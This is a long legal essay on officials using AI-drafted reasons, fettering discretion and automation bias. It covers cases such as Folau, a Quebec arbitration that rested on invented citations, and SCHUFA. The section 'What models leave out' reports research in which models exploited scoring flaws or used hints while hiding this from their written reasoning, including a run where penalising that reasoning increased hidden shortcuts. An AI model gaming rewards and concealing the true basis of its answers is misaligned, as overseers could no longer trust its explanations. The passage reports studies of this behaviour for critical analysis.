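Canadian courts are similarly wary of explanations first given during litigation. In *Stemijon Investments* (2011), a tax official refused to waive penalties and later swore an affidavit that described broader reasoning than the refusal letter did. The Federal Court of Appeal would not let the affidavit fill the gaps in the letter. Under *Vavilov*, judges also cannot supply better reasons on an official's behalf.

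These rules check when the reasons appeared. That used to be a fair guide to whether the reasons were the official's own, because writing several careful pages took hours, and few people would do that before a decision they had not thought about. A language model can produce the same pages in a minute, so an official can now have reasons with the right date without having thought about the decision.

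### Borrowed words

Courts reviewed reasons written in someone else's words before language models existed. *Cojocaru v British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013) arose from a birth in which a baby suffered brain damage. The trial judge found for the family, but he had copied 321 of his judgment's 368 paragraphs almost entirely from the family's written submissions without saying so. The hospital and its staff argued that he had not decided the case himself.

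The Supreme Court of Canada called the copying poor practice but accepted the judgment as the judge's own. Courts presume that judges do their duty, so the hospital had to show that a reasonable, informed observer would think he had not considered the issues. He had rejected some of the family's arguments, which someone merely copying would have been unlikely to do. The Court still overturned most of his findings of liability, because they were wrong rather than because he had copied.

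An Australian minister left fewer signs of independent thought. In *Folau v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), Moses Folau, a New Zealander who had lived in Australia since he was five, went to the Federal Court of Australia to challenge the cancellation of his visa, which followed convictions for violence. His solicitors formally asked the minister to admit that he had signed, unchanged, the draft reasons for every such cancellation or refusal since taking office about 15 months earlier. The minister's lawyers replied that they neither admitted nor disputed this, which counted as an admission under the court's rules.

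Folau conceded that the minister could use a draft, but only if it "actually reflected" his own reasoning. He argued that two people rarely weigh so many factors in the same way, so it was implausible that the staff had predicted the minister's thinking perfectly every time. A simple calculation supports his argument. If a careful minister would want to change one draft in ten, the chance of signing 50 in a row unchanged would be about one in 200.

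The argument is weaker than it looks. Staff who know a minister's views can write to suit them, and a busy minister may let a clumsy sentence stand. The admission also covered only cancellations and refusals. The department's draft reasons supported cancelling the visa, so if the minister had disagreed with a draft, he might have let the person keep the visa, and that case would not have been counted.

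All three judges dismissed the appeal. The minister had received the full file, selected the option to cancel, and signed statements that the attached reasons were his. Justices Murphy and Burley still found his practice worrying. They said that he could not "merely rubber stamp" the department's reasons, and that he had to decide that a draft accurately reflected his own reasons before adopting it. Folau lost because he could not prove that the minister had failed to do this. The two judges suggested that a challenge might succeed in another case with better evidence, such as the minister's answers to compulsory written questions.

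Both cases therefore depended on proof. Justices Murphy and Burley set a demanding standard, but a signature provided most of what was needed to meet it.

### An award built on cases that did not exist

In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court ruled in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*. The dispute began when a care home operator claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health body for keeping beds available before the first resident arrived. Their agreement required written notice of a dispute within 90 days. The operator's association gave notice almost three years after the health body's final refusal, and a private arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

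The arbitrator supported this conclusion with a scholarly article, three court judgments and an earlier arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, the judgments' reference numbers belonged to unrelated cases, and the award did not exist. The arbitrator cited other cases only when summarising the parties' arguments, so every authority he cited for his own legal reasoning was invented.

Quebec's rules on private arbitration did not allow Justice Sheehan to set the award aside for a mistake of law. The arbitrator's conclusion may have been correct anyway, since the Quebec Court of Appeal had upheld a comparable 120-day notice requirement in 2012, but the arbitrator did not use that precedent.

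The judge struck down the award because he found that the arbitrator had delegated his decision. The parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to his own decision. The health body argued that finding he had used AI required an expert. The judge replied that the use of AI had only to be more likely than not. He inferred from the false references that the arbitrator had handed over his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome". Reading real cases might have changed the arbitrator's mind, so the breach had probably affected the result. The judge ordered the parties to choose another arbitrator.

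The evidence does not fully support the inference. The invented references show that the arbitrator did not check them, but he may still have decided for himself at the hearing that the claim was late, and then asked a program for supporting cases. Setting the award aside was still right, because an arbitrator who relies entirely on authorities he has not read has not worked out whether the law supports his decision.

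Lawyers disagree about the scope of the ruling. Blake (2026), in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, reads it as a rule that decision-makers must write their own reasons and may not delegate the task to anyone, including AI. Some of the judge's statements support this reading. But the judge also accepted help from clerks and research assistants, saw nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool, and said that minor use in drafting might not be fatal. He distinguished the Chinook cases because officers had made the decisions in those cases.

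In *You Couldn't Make it Up* (Administrative Law Matters), Daly draws a narrower lesson that fits the judgment better, namely that an official may use AI to explain a decision more clearly but not to make it. Although deliberations are normally secret, he thinks invented references could justify a court in asking how the decision-maker used AI, including what instructions they gave it.

### Verified by an officer

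A Canadian immigration case suggests that a human check can miss even an obvious error. In February 2026 the immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. Powell (2026), an immigration lawyer, writes in the newspaper column *When AI gets it wrong* that the refusal letter said Adé's duties did not match the work experience she claimed, and described her as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. She was a researcher at McMaster University and had never claimed to do such work.

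The letter carried a disclaimer that the department had used generative AI and that an officer had verified all the generated content. The disclaimer also stated that AI had neither made nor recommended the decision, according to the Toronto Star, as quoted in haroldbasset's post on the technology site Slashdot, *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. An earlier official note, IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, had stated that the department did not allow generative AI tools such as ChatGPT to support decisions on applications. The department reopened the file after Dr Adé's lawyer asked it to reconsider.

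Nobody has published what the officer saw. A model may have made up the duties, or somebody may have mixed two applicants' files. Either way, an officer who compared the letter with the application would have noticed the error, so the statement that an officer had verified the text was weak evidence that anyone had checked it.

The duty to give reasons worked here because the mistake was specific enough for Dr Adé to see that the letter described someone else. If the model had written that her experience "did not sufficiently demonstrate the required duties", the refusal would have been just as wrong, but she might have thought her paperwork was at fault.

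### Are good reasons enough?

If AI drafting improves, a language model could write reasons that are accurate, answer the applicant's arguments and cite real cases. Lawyers disagree about whether it should matter that a model wrote them.

The legal scholar Robert Diab argues in *Vavilov and Generative AI*, an article in the Alberta Law Review, that a decision made by AI could be reasonable if its reasons met the standard that courts apply to people. He reads *Vavilov* as concerned with how cogent the stated reasons are, not with how they were produced. In recent experiments, models given the parties' submissions and the relevant law produced persuasive, legally grounded reasons. Earlier writers had assumed that AI could not satisfy *Vavilov* because it could not give reasons and nobody could see how it worked.

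Much in the Canadian cases supports him. Judges begin with the reasons, ask whether they are coherent and respond to the arguments, and do not investigate the official's psychology. A clear answer to each of the baker's arguments is also more useful to the applicant than two lines from an overworked officer, even if the officer sincerely meant them.

Opponents reply that reasons justify a decision only if someone actually based the decision on them. They too can cite *Vavilov*, under which even a reasonable outcome cannot stand if the decision-maker reached it on an improper basis, as Fillmore Riley's *Key takeaways from the Supreme Court's decision* notes. Justice Sheehan quoted the American scholar Richard Re, who argues that a judge's authority depends on the judge having given an adequate justification, even if somebody else could have supplied one.

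Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, argues most fully that a person must engage with each case, except in simple, low-stakes matters such as fishing licences, where he accepts automation. He relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, in which the Australian judges required the minister to apply his own mind to the objectors' representations. He discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a Google model read the transcripts and evidence from unemployment benefit appeals and draft rulings, which a human referee would then sign or revise. The state expected this to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

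His argument that a model cannot stand in for a law clerk is weak. He says a model merely predicts the next word, whereas a clerk understands the facts, but how a model produces text does not show whether the text is right. A more serious problem is that, once the referee signs, a Nevada court may not substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's. If the model is wrong about whether a worker resigned or lost the job, and the referee spends five minutes on the file, the worker may be left with a finding that no person made.

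In Law360's *Duty to give AI reasons*, Daniel Escott makes a more practical objection, that a process becomes unfair if the decision-maker cannot explain the rationale AI produced. An officer who can answer questions about the draft without looking at it has probably thought about it, even if AI wrote it.

Part of the dispute comes from treating the quality of reasons and the authority to decide as one question. Diab may be right that a model's reasons can satisfy *Vavilov*, but a court could still set the decision aside because the statute assigned it to an officer who did not make it. The Quebec ruling was about authority, and Justice Sheehan left open whether a reasonable decision could stand despite such a breach in ordinary judicial review.

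The remaining case is an official who makes the decision, but on a model's advice. If the officer has already refused the baker because of the junction and asks a program to write up the refusal, the officer can check the draft against their own reasons, as *Folau* requires. If the officer instead asks the program whether to grant the licence, finds its answer convincing and signs, the stated reasons are sincerely the officer's, but they may not be why the program recommended refusal. The program might have recommended it because of the baker's surname and then generated a sound paragraph about traffic.

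### What models leave out

Researchers call a model's explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested this by giving models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or a line saying that someone had obtained the answer without authorisation. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had almost certainly used the hint, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

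When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its explanation mentioned the hint 25% of the time. For DeepSeek R1, the figure was 39%. Claude's unfaithful explanations were on average longer than its faithful ones, so a reader could not take detail as a sign of honesty. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings their explanations mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

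*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) reports a similar finding without planted hints. The researchers asked models whether X was bigger than Y, and then whether Y was bigger than X. Some models answered yes both times and wrote a plausible argument for each answer. This happened in 13% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

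The experiments show that a model can write a coherent explanation that leaves out what decided the answer. But the rates vary too widely with the test to estimate how often a benefits ruling would conceal its real basis. The models are also all old now, and a multiple-choice quiz with a planted hint is very different from a hearing transcript.

Google's October 2026 report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but that did not mean it took fewer, because the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

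Public bodies could make the same mistake on purpose. Suppose a department trains a drafting tool on past decisions and penalises any draft that mentions a forbidden factor, because such drafts lose in court. The tool might learn to ignore the baker's campaign against the mayor, or it might learn to continue to hold it against the baker without mentioning it. The department would see the same improvement in its drafts either way.

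### Would human reasons pass?

People are not very good at reporting what caused their decisions either. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the stockings and never mentioned the position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

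An experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2005) comes closer to the problem of signing a draft. They showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed the switch in only about a quarter of cases. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the wrong face had.

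A minister who signs a well-written draft could easily do the same. If a court later asks whether the draft reflected the minister's own reasons, the minister may sincerely say yes, because the minister adopted those reasons on reading the draft. That makes the *Folau* requirement harder to enforce than the judges may have realised.

The law requires that officials honestly relied on the reasons they state and did not secretly rely on a forbidden factor. This is more modest than requiring a complete and accurate account of what caused a decision, which no court has asked for and human officials could not give either. Officials can meet the legal standard, and those who break it by lying may lose a case or a career.

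Diab's opponents are therefore wrong to assume that human reasons reliably reveal the real basis of a decision, but a model's reasons may still deserve less trust. An officer who has to write the refusal may discover that the accident reports concern another street, and would have less occasion to check them if given a finished draft. A tendency in a widely used model also affects every office that uses it, whereas one officer's prejudice affects only that officer's files.

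The model has one advantage over an officer, who cannot forget a file and decide it afresh. An agency can run the same application again without the baker's surname, or without the campaign against the mayor, and see whether the recommendation changes. If removing the surname turns 12 refusals out of 200 into grants, and repeated runs of the unaltered files do not produce similar changes, then the surname affects the recommendations, even if the written reasons about traffic are good.

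## The rule against fettering discretion, and reliance on algorithmic outputs

An official can give good reasons for a decision without having treated it as open. When parliament gives officials a discretion, they must use it in each case. They may not fetter it, which means giving it up in advance by treating a policy, an instruction or a computer's output as binding. English judges developed the rule in cases about officials who applied their own policy too rigidly or obeyed somebody else, and officials who rely on software can make either mistake.

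### Policies with room for exceptions

In *R v Port of London Authority, ex parte Kynoch* (1919), a company that owned land beside the Thames wanted to build a deep-water wharf. The port authority refused permission because Parliament had given the authority itself the job of providing such facilities. The Court of Appeal upheld the refusal because the authority had fully considered the proposal. Lord Justice Bankes said that an authority may adopt a policy, tell applicants about it, and decide against them "unless there is something exceptional" in their case. But he said it may not decide in advance to refuse every application of a certain kind without hearing it.

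In *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords considered how precise a policy for exercising discretion could be. The Board of Trade could make grants towards new industrial plant, normally 20% of the cost, but its policy was to refuse grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen, a maker of industrial gases, had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, so it stood to lose about £800,000 in grants.

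Lord Reid saw no great difference between a policy and a rule. A ministry that has dealt with many similar applications will almost certainly have a policy precise enough to call a rule. He had no objection to this, provided that the ministry was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". It could do so by considering written submissions. The Board's officials had carefully considered everything the company had to say, so they could keep the £25 limit.

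Viscount Dilhorne agreed with the result but thought it "somewhat pointless" to make officials consider applications that their policy had already ruled out. He preferred to let people argue for a change of policy. His doubt is reasonable, because an official can listen to everyone and never make an exception. But the people who write a policy cannot foresee every case. A £25 limit presumably spares officials from processing claims for cheap items such as hammers and buckets, but a buyer of 200,000 identical cylinders can at least point out that one claim would cover them all.

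In *Hippolyte v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the Court of Appeal applied the rule to the Windrush Scheme, which helps long-settled Commonwealth citizens and some of their children to secure their immigration status. Jeanell Hippolyte, whose father had come from St Lucia in 1956, met every condition except continuous residence, because she had left Britain in 2002 when her student visa ran out. The Home Office said it had not considered it appropriate to use discretion because she did not meet a mandatory requirement. But the Immigration Act gave the minister a wide power to let people stay, and the minister had written the requirement herself.

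The Court of Appeal ruled in her favour. Lord Justice Singh explained that a policy's wording can be unqualified, as long as officials are in fact willing to consider exceptions. Capsticks' *Discretion restated* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, adds that the department could have a policy on how people should ask for an exception, but could not refuse to consider a request merely because it was on the wrong form. The same reasoning applies to a council whose website accepts only the answers its software can process. If a baker applying for a street stall cannot mention that the road closes to traffic on market days, the council has excluded that information before any officer sees the application.

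### Obeying someone else

In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel from high-quality farmland. The housing minister, who had the power to decide, explained that his policy was to release such land only if the agriculture minister did not object. The agriculture minister objected, so the housing minister refused. The High Court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect handed the decision to a colleague whom parliament had not empowered to make it.

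He could lawfully have asked for his colleague's advice, given it great weight and refused permission because he found it convincing. Advice becomes dictation when the official is not prepared to disagree with it. *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (Sales, 2024), a lecture by one of the judges in the Heathrow case, makes the same distinction for software. Lord Sales thinks that officials may use an automated recommendation if they exercise meaningful oversight, have the authority and competence to change the result, and have considered all the relevant data.

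Sales also worries that automated systems apply one statistical model uniformly and cannot respond to circumstances they were not trained to handle. That describes a scoring formula better than a current language model, which can read the baker's letter about market days and recommend an exception. Flexible software reduces the danger that concerned the judges in *British Oxygen*, but not the danger in *Lavender*. The agriculture minister could presumably have made exceptions too, and an officer who always follows a flexible model's recommendations still leaves the decision to the model.

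### The pull of consistency

Policies exist largely so that officials treat similar people alike. If one officer refuses stalls within 20 metres of a junction and another allows them, the baker's licence depends on which officer handles the application. Courts therefore enforce consistency. Under the principle from *Mandalia v Home Secretary* (2015), a public authority must follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to (Luo, 2025, *Security, the Sussexes and Sir Geoffrey's Judgments*).

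To extend his visa, Mr Mandalia, a student from India, had to show that he had held enough money for 28 days, but his bank statement covered only 22. Under the department's instructions, caseworkers were supposed to ask for missing evidence in such cases, but the caseworker refused the application without asking. The UK Supreme Court held the refusal unlawful because the caseworker had departed from policy for no good reason, whereas Ms Hippolyte won because officials would not consider departing from theirs.

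An official can follow both rules by treating the policy as the default and departing from it only for a reason. An officer obeys both if they read the baker's letter, find nothing that distinguishes the site from other dangerous ones, and apply the 20-metre limit. It is harder to follow both when many applicants have the same good reason for an exception. If half of all applicants say that a refusal would ruin them, an officer who makes an exception for each has abandoned the policy, but refusing them all may make it seem that the officer isn't listening.

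Sales says consistency is one of the real advantages of automation, because no human official can check a decision against every earlier one. But he cites an older ruling that an authority may not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases". He also notes that the Supreme Court regards equal treatment as generally desirable but not as a separate legal requirement. If a recommendation leaves out something important about the applicant, a department would therefore struggle to defend it by showing that the software leaves out the same thing for everyone.

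### The German approach

German law deals with the problem more systematically. Section 40 of the administrative procedure act requires an authority with discretion to exercise it in line with the purpose of the power and within its legal limits. Under section 114 of the code for the administrative courts, judges check whether the authority went beyond those limits or used its discretion for the wrong purpose, but they do not choose the outcome themselves. German lawyers treat a failure to exercise discretion at all (*Ermessensausfall*) as a separate error, even if the authority could lawfully have reached the same outcome.

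The wording of a decision often shows the error. An officer who writes that the baker's licence "must be refused" because of the junction, when the statute says officers may grant or refuse it, seems not to have known they had a choice. Section 114 also lets an authority add to its reasoning during a lawsuit, which is more generous than the American rule in *Chenery*. But an authority that did not exercise its discretion when it made the decision cannot do so for the first time in court.

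Section 35a of the act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. A margin of judgment is room to assess something that a court cannot easily reassess, such as the quality of an exam answer. The Tax Code's own rule for automated tax assessments uses slightly different words for full automation, but *Germany* (2026), a report on automated administrative decisions there, explains that the two phrases mean the same thing.

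Under section 35a, officials can know before they buy software whether they may use it to make a decision, whereas the English rule mostly gives applicants an argument for challenging the decision afterwards. But section 35a covers only decisions that software makes alone. If a council has an officer click "approve" on each recommendation, the section no longer applies, and the question is again whether the officer exercised any discretion.

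### Three ways to use a score

Suppose the council buys a program that rates the danger of each proposed stall from 0 to 100. Officers might use this score in three ways, and the law treats each differently.

The council could tell officers to refuse every application that scores above 70. This is a policy like the £25 limit. It is lawful if the council had proper grounds for choosing 70 and officers will still consider a baker's explanation of why the score is misleading for that site.

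Even without such an instruction, the council's officers might fall into the habit of refusing every application scored above 70. Such a habit is harder to defend than an instruction, because nobody chose the threshold or considered whether it was sensible. It is also harder to discover, because the officers may sincerely say that they decide each case for themselves, and applicants can't argue for an exception to a rule they haven't been told about.

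An officer could instead read the score alongside the accident reports and the baker's letter, and judge whether the score is right about this site. That officer has not fettered their discretion, even if they agree with the score in every case that month.

A dispute over council ratings shows how hard it can be to tell whether an authority is applying its own rule or deferring to another body's score. The Audit Commission rated English councils and had a rule that any council with zero stars for social care, as awarded by the Commission for Social Care Inspection, could be rated no better than "weak" overall. The London borough of Ealing had earned enough points for "good" but had just received zero stars. According to Cirell and Bennett in *The CPAs Achilles heel*, Ealing's current social care was as good as that of some two-star councils, but it received no stars because inspectors thought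 less of its capacity to improve.

The High Court quashed the rating. Community Care, a trade publication for social workers, reported the judge's view that the downgrading was "an automatic consequence of someone else's decision". The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 2005. It held that the Audit Commission must have known how the inspectors weighted their criteria and must have adopted those weightings as its own, so it had not delegated anything. Cirell and Bennett's *Curtain falls on Ealing review* (2005) objects that the Commission had never argued this. Cirell had advised the losing council, but the objection is a good one, because the judges credited the Commission with a choice it had not claimed to have made.

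Even on the Court of Appeal's generous approach, an authority has to be familiar with a score before it can adopt the score's weightings as its own. A council can say that it shares the danger score's priorities if it knows what the score measures and how heavily it counts traffic against pavement width, but that would be difficult if the supplier kept the weights secret. In *Bridges*, the police could not satisfy their equality duty by pointing to a manufacturer's confidentiality, and a court might well be as unsympathetic here.

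### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, also arose from a dispute over secret weights. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what it held about her. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it said were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

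The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on the score. It rejected the argument of SCHUFA, the German credit agency, that it only prepared information for lenders. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank that received an insufficient score refused the loan "in almost all cases".

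The judges wanted to close a gap. If only the bank counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its scoring, and the bank could not explain that logic because it didn't know it. Under the ruling, this scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that authorises it with suitable safeguards. The judges left the German court to decide whether German law provided that authority.

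The ruling takes the opposite approach to *Pintarich*, where the Australian majority found no decision because no official had reached one. The European judges looked at what the score did to the applicant, so it made no difference that nobody at SCHUFA had thought about her. This avoids the hardest question in the law of fettering, which is what the official was thinking. But the judges did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score, and "almost all cases" is easy to apply only at the extreme. A bank that rejects 70% of applicants with low scores might be relying heavily on the score, or it might be finding the same weaknesses for itself.

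The regulation also covers public authorities, so the ruling matters for the council's danger score. If a high score leads to a refusal in nearly every case, the scoring may itself be an automated decision, even if the council's guidance is that officers should decide for themselves.

### Automation bias as a legal argument

Psychologists have studied the habit of following the score for decades. They call it automation bias and first noticed it in airline cockpits. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined it in 1996 as using automated cues in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, the baker's officer overlooks a dangerous junction because the program did not flag it. In a commission error, the officer refuses a safe stall because the program wrongly recommended refusal.

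Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, think existing law offers several ways to challenge automation bias, although British courts had not yet applied these principles to it when they wrote. An officer who looks only at the score may have ignored a mandatory factor or failed to make proper inquiries. An officer who follows the score without reflection may have fettered their discretion.

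The first of these arguments is the easiest to run because a court can see that the reasons omit something without knowing why, as in the Chinook cases. Fettering is harder to argue. Kazim and Tomlinson imagine a tool that sorts cases by risk, with everyone it marks as high-risk then receiving an adverse decision. A court would have to decide whether officials had become dependent on the tool. Few officials will admit that they simply followed it, so the evidence is more likely to be statistics on how often they depart from it. The government may not collect those statistics in enough detail, or publish them.

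Research gives some idea of when to suspect automation bias. Kazim and Tomlinson cite a 2012 review of 74 papers, which found the bias fairly robust across fields. People are more prone to it when they are juggling several tasks or when the output is complicated to check. Having too little to do can also make them careless. In one 2003 study, participants trusted an automated aid at first, then lost that trust when they saw it make mistakes. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, participants trusted it more, even where that trust was unwarranted. Training a department's staff in the weaknesses of its software may therefore reassure them more than it warns them.

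### Experiments on people who receive advice

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran the first experiments on automation bias in public administration, in the Netherlands in 2020 and 2021. Participants imagined that they sat on a school board and had to decide whether to renew teachers' contracts. For each teacher they received a written evaluation and a number that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the number, and others that a human expert had.

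In the first two studies, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the expert, and the small differences were not statistically significant. In the third, with 1,345 civil servants, participants were less likely to follow the algorithm. The researchers attributed this to a scandal that had just broken, in which the Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of possible benefit fraud.

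In the second study, participants were also significantly more likely to act on the lowest score when the teacher who received it had a traditionally Moroccan name instead of a Dutch one. The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern, perhaps again because of the scandal.

These results are reassuring about algorithms in particular, but they provide little evidence about fettering, because the experiments measured whether people defer to a machine more than to a person. An official who gives in to both equally would show no automation bias on this measure but would still be acting unlawfully, as the minister in *Lavender* did by deferring to a person.

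The participants had also rarely worked with algorithms, and nobody had yet offered them a chatbot that produces explanations in fluent prose. The more recent *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had been trained to use AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

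The doctors often missed errors they had the skill to notice. But the study was small, and a good current model would not be wrong in half of its cases. The study also compared bad advice with good advice, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better without any advice.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Some participants had to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Labelling data is very different from deciding whether someone may stay in a country, but the finding bears on SweetREX, the American deregulation tool, because its users had to give reasons only when they disagreed with it. If an agency makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, it should expect its staff to disagree less often, regardless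 of how good the recommendations are.

### What an override rate shows

An official overrides the software by departing from its recommendation. A low override rate does not by itself prove that officials are rubber-stamping, because they also have little to override when the software's recommendations are good.

Suppose three councils each receive 1,000 recommendations to grant or refuse a licence, and officers in each council override 20. Suppose also that every application has a right answer.

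| Wrong recommendations | What the officers do | Overrides | Wrong decisions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Catch all 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 200 | Catch 20 and miss 180 | 20 | 180 |
| 20 | Override 20 cases at random | 20 | About 39 |

All three councils report an override rate of 2%. The first has an accurate tool and attentive officers, while the second has a poor tool and inattentive officers. The third council's officers make matters worse, because they probably miss nearly all the wrong recommendations and reverse about 20 right ones, perhaps because somebody told them that an override rate of zero would look bad in court.

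In general, the override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that officers override, and *f* is the share of right ones that they override. For the second council this is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0, or 2%. Attentive officers have a high *c* and a low *f*, but nobody can work out either from the override rate alone.

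A high override rate doesn't show careful thought either. Kazim and Tomlinson describe Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a recommendation based on a risk score. The judges were more likely to override it in favour of harsher conditions for black defendants than for similar white defendants. They were exercising discretion, but in a way few people would want to encourage.

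The rate is more informative with a baseline. A council could have its officers decide a random sample of applications before they see the program's recommendation. If they disagree with it in 15% of those cases, but in only 2% of similar cases where they see it first, then seeing the recommendation changes their decision in at least 13% of cases. This would be strong evidence of influence, which is what mattered in the SCHUFA case. It would not prove fettering, because the officers may have genuinely changed their minds after the recommendation drew their attention to something they had missed.

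Evidence of fettering is more likely to come from the applicants who asked for an exception. Out of the council's 1,000 applicants, perhaps 30 raised something the program could not have taken into account, such as the road that closes on market days. If the officers responded to what each of those 30 had raised and still refused them all, they may have been strict, but they did consider what the applicants said. If all 30 received the same paragraph about the danger score, a court would have good grounds to conclude that the officers had treated the score as binding, even if they overrode it in some other cases.

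## How courts infer deliberation from the record

Officials know how they reached a decision, but the person challenging it usually does not. Thirty refusals that all repeat the same paragraph about a danger score would be strong evidence, but a single baker would see only one. Courts therefore have rules about who must produce evidence of an official's thinking, what kinds of evidence they will look at, and what they may infer when nobody produces any.

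### Who has to prove what

The challenger has to prove that the official failed to consider what the law required. American courts add a presumption of regularity. In *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), the Supreme Court said judges should assume officials did their duty unless clear evidence shows otherwise. Australian judges take a similar approach. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), three Federal Court judges said they would not lightly find that a minister had failed to think about a case, and that such a finding needs clear evidence.

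An agency could hardly function if it had to prove that it had thought properly about every decision. But the presumption that it has done so favors the agency, which already holds most of the evidence. American courts also restrict questioning of the official who made the decision, which is the most obvious way to get more evidence.

That restriction comes from *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the last Supreme Court decision in the dispute about stockyard fees. The trial court had let the market agencies' lawyers question the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his staff. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary should never have had to answer. Lawyers cannot question a judge about how he reached his judgment, and Frankfurter thought that administrators deserved the same respect. The decision made it much harder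 to check whether officials had followed the Court's 1936 ruling that the one who decides must hear.

Without the rule, ministers and agency heads would spend much of their time in court, and their answers might be unreliable. In the experiment with switched photographs, most participants sincerely explained a choice they had not made. But the rule leaves some reasonable suspicions untested. In 1974 vitamin makers wanted to question a new head of the Food and Drug Administration, who had signed complicated regulations on food supplements within two weeks of taking office. The federal appeals court in New York refused to allow it because the makers had not made a strong showing of bad faith.

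The bad-faith test comes from *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). The Transportation Secretary had approved federal money for a six-lane highway through a park in Memphis. The law allowed this only if there was no feasible and prudent alternative, but he gave no reasons at the time. In court, the government relied on sworn statements that officials had written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court treated these as after-the-fact justifications and told the trial court to examine the full administrative record, meaning everything before the Secretary when he decided.

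Justice Marshall accepted the presumption of regularity but said that it did not shield the decision from "a thorough, probing, in-depth review". He added that when officials made written findings at the time, a court may question them only if the challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Without such findings, questioning the officials may be the only way to learn why they decided as they did.

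Written findings protect an agency from questioning unless the challenger can show bad faith, even if a language model drafted the findings.

### Candour and silence

British courts depend more on the government's cooperation. A public body facing judicial review owes the court a duty of candour. It must explain fully and accurately how it made the decision and disclose facts that help the other side. Judges seldom order it to hand over documents, and they seldom let anyone cross-examine its officials. In *Huddleston* (1986), where a student challenged the refusal of a grant, Sir John Donaldson said the parties should proceed "with all the cards face upwards on the table", because the authority starts with most of the cards.

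The duty works only if officials are honest and their lawyers ask the right questions. In 2022 the High Court found that the Home Office had breached it in a case about phones seized from migrants arriving in small boats. The department had at first denied having a blanket policy of seizing phones, but later admitted it. A department can also breach the duty unintentionally. If its lawyers don't know that a caseworker asked a chatbot about the file, they will leave the chatbot out of their explanation.

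Judges can also draw inferences from what written reasons leave out. In *Yusuf* (2001), the High Court of Australia considered a statute that required a tribunal to set out its findings on every material question of fact. If the tribunal's reasons did not mention a matter, a court could infer that the tribunal had not thought it material. If the matter was material under the law, the omission reveals an error.

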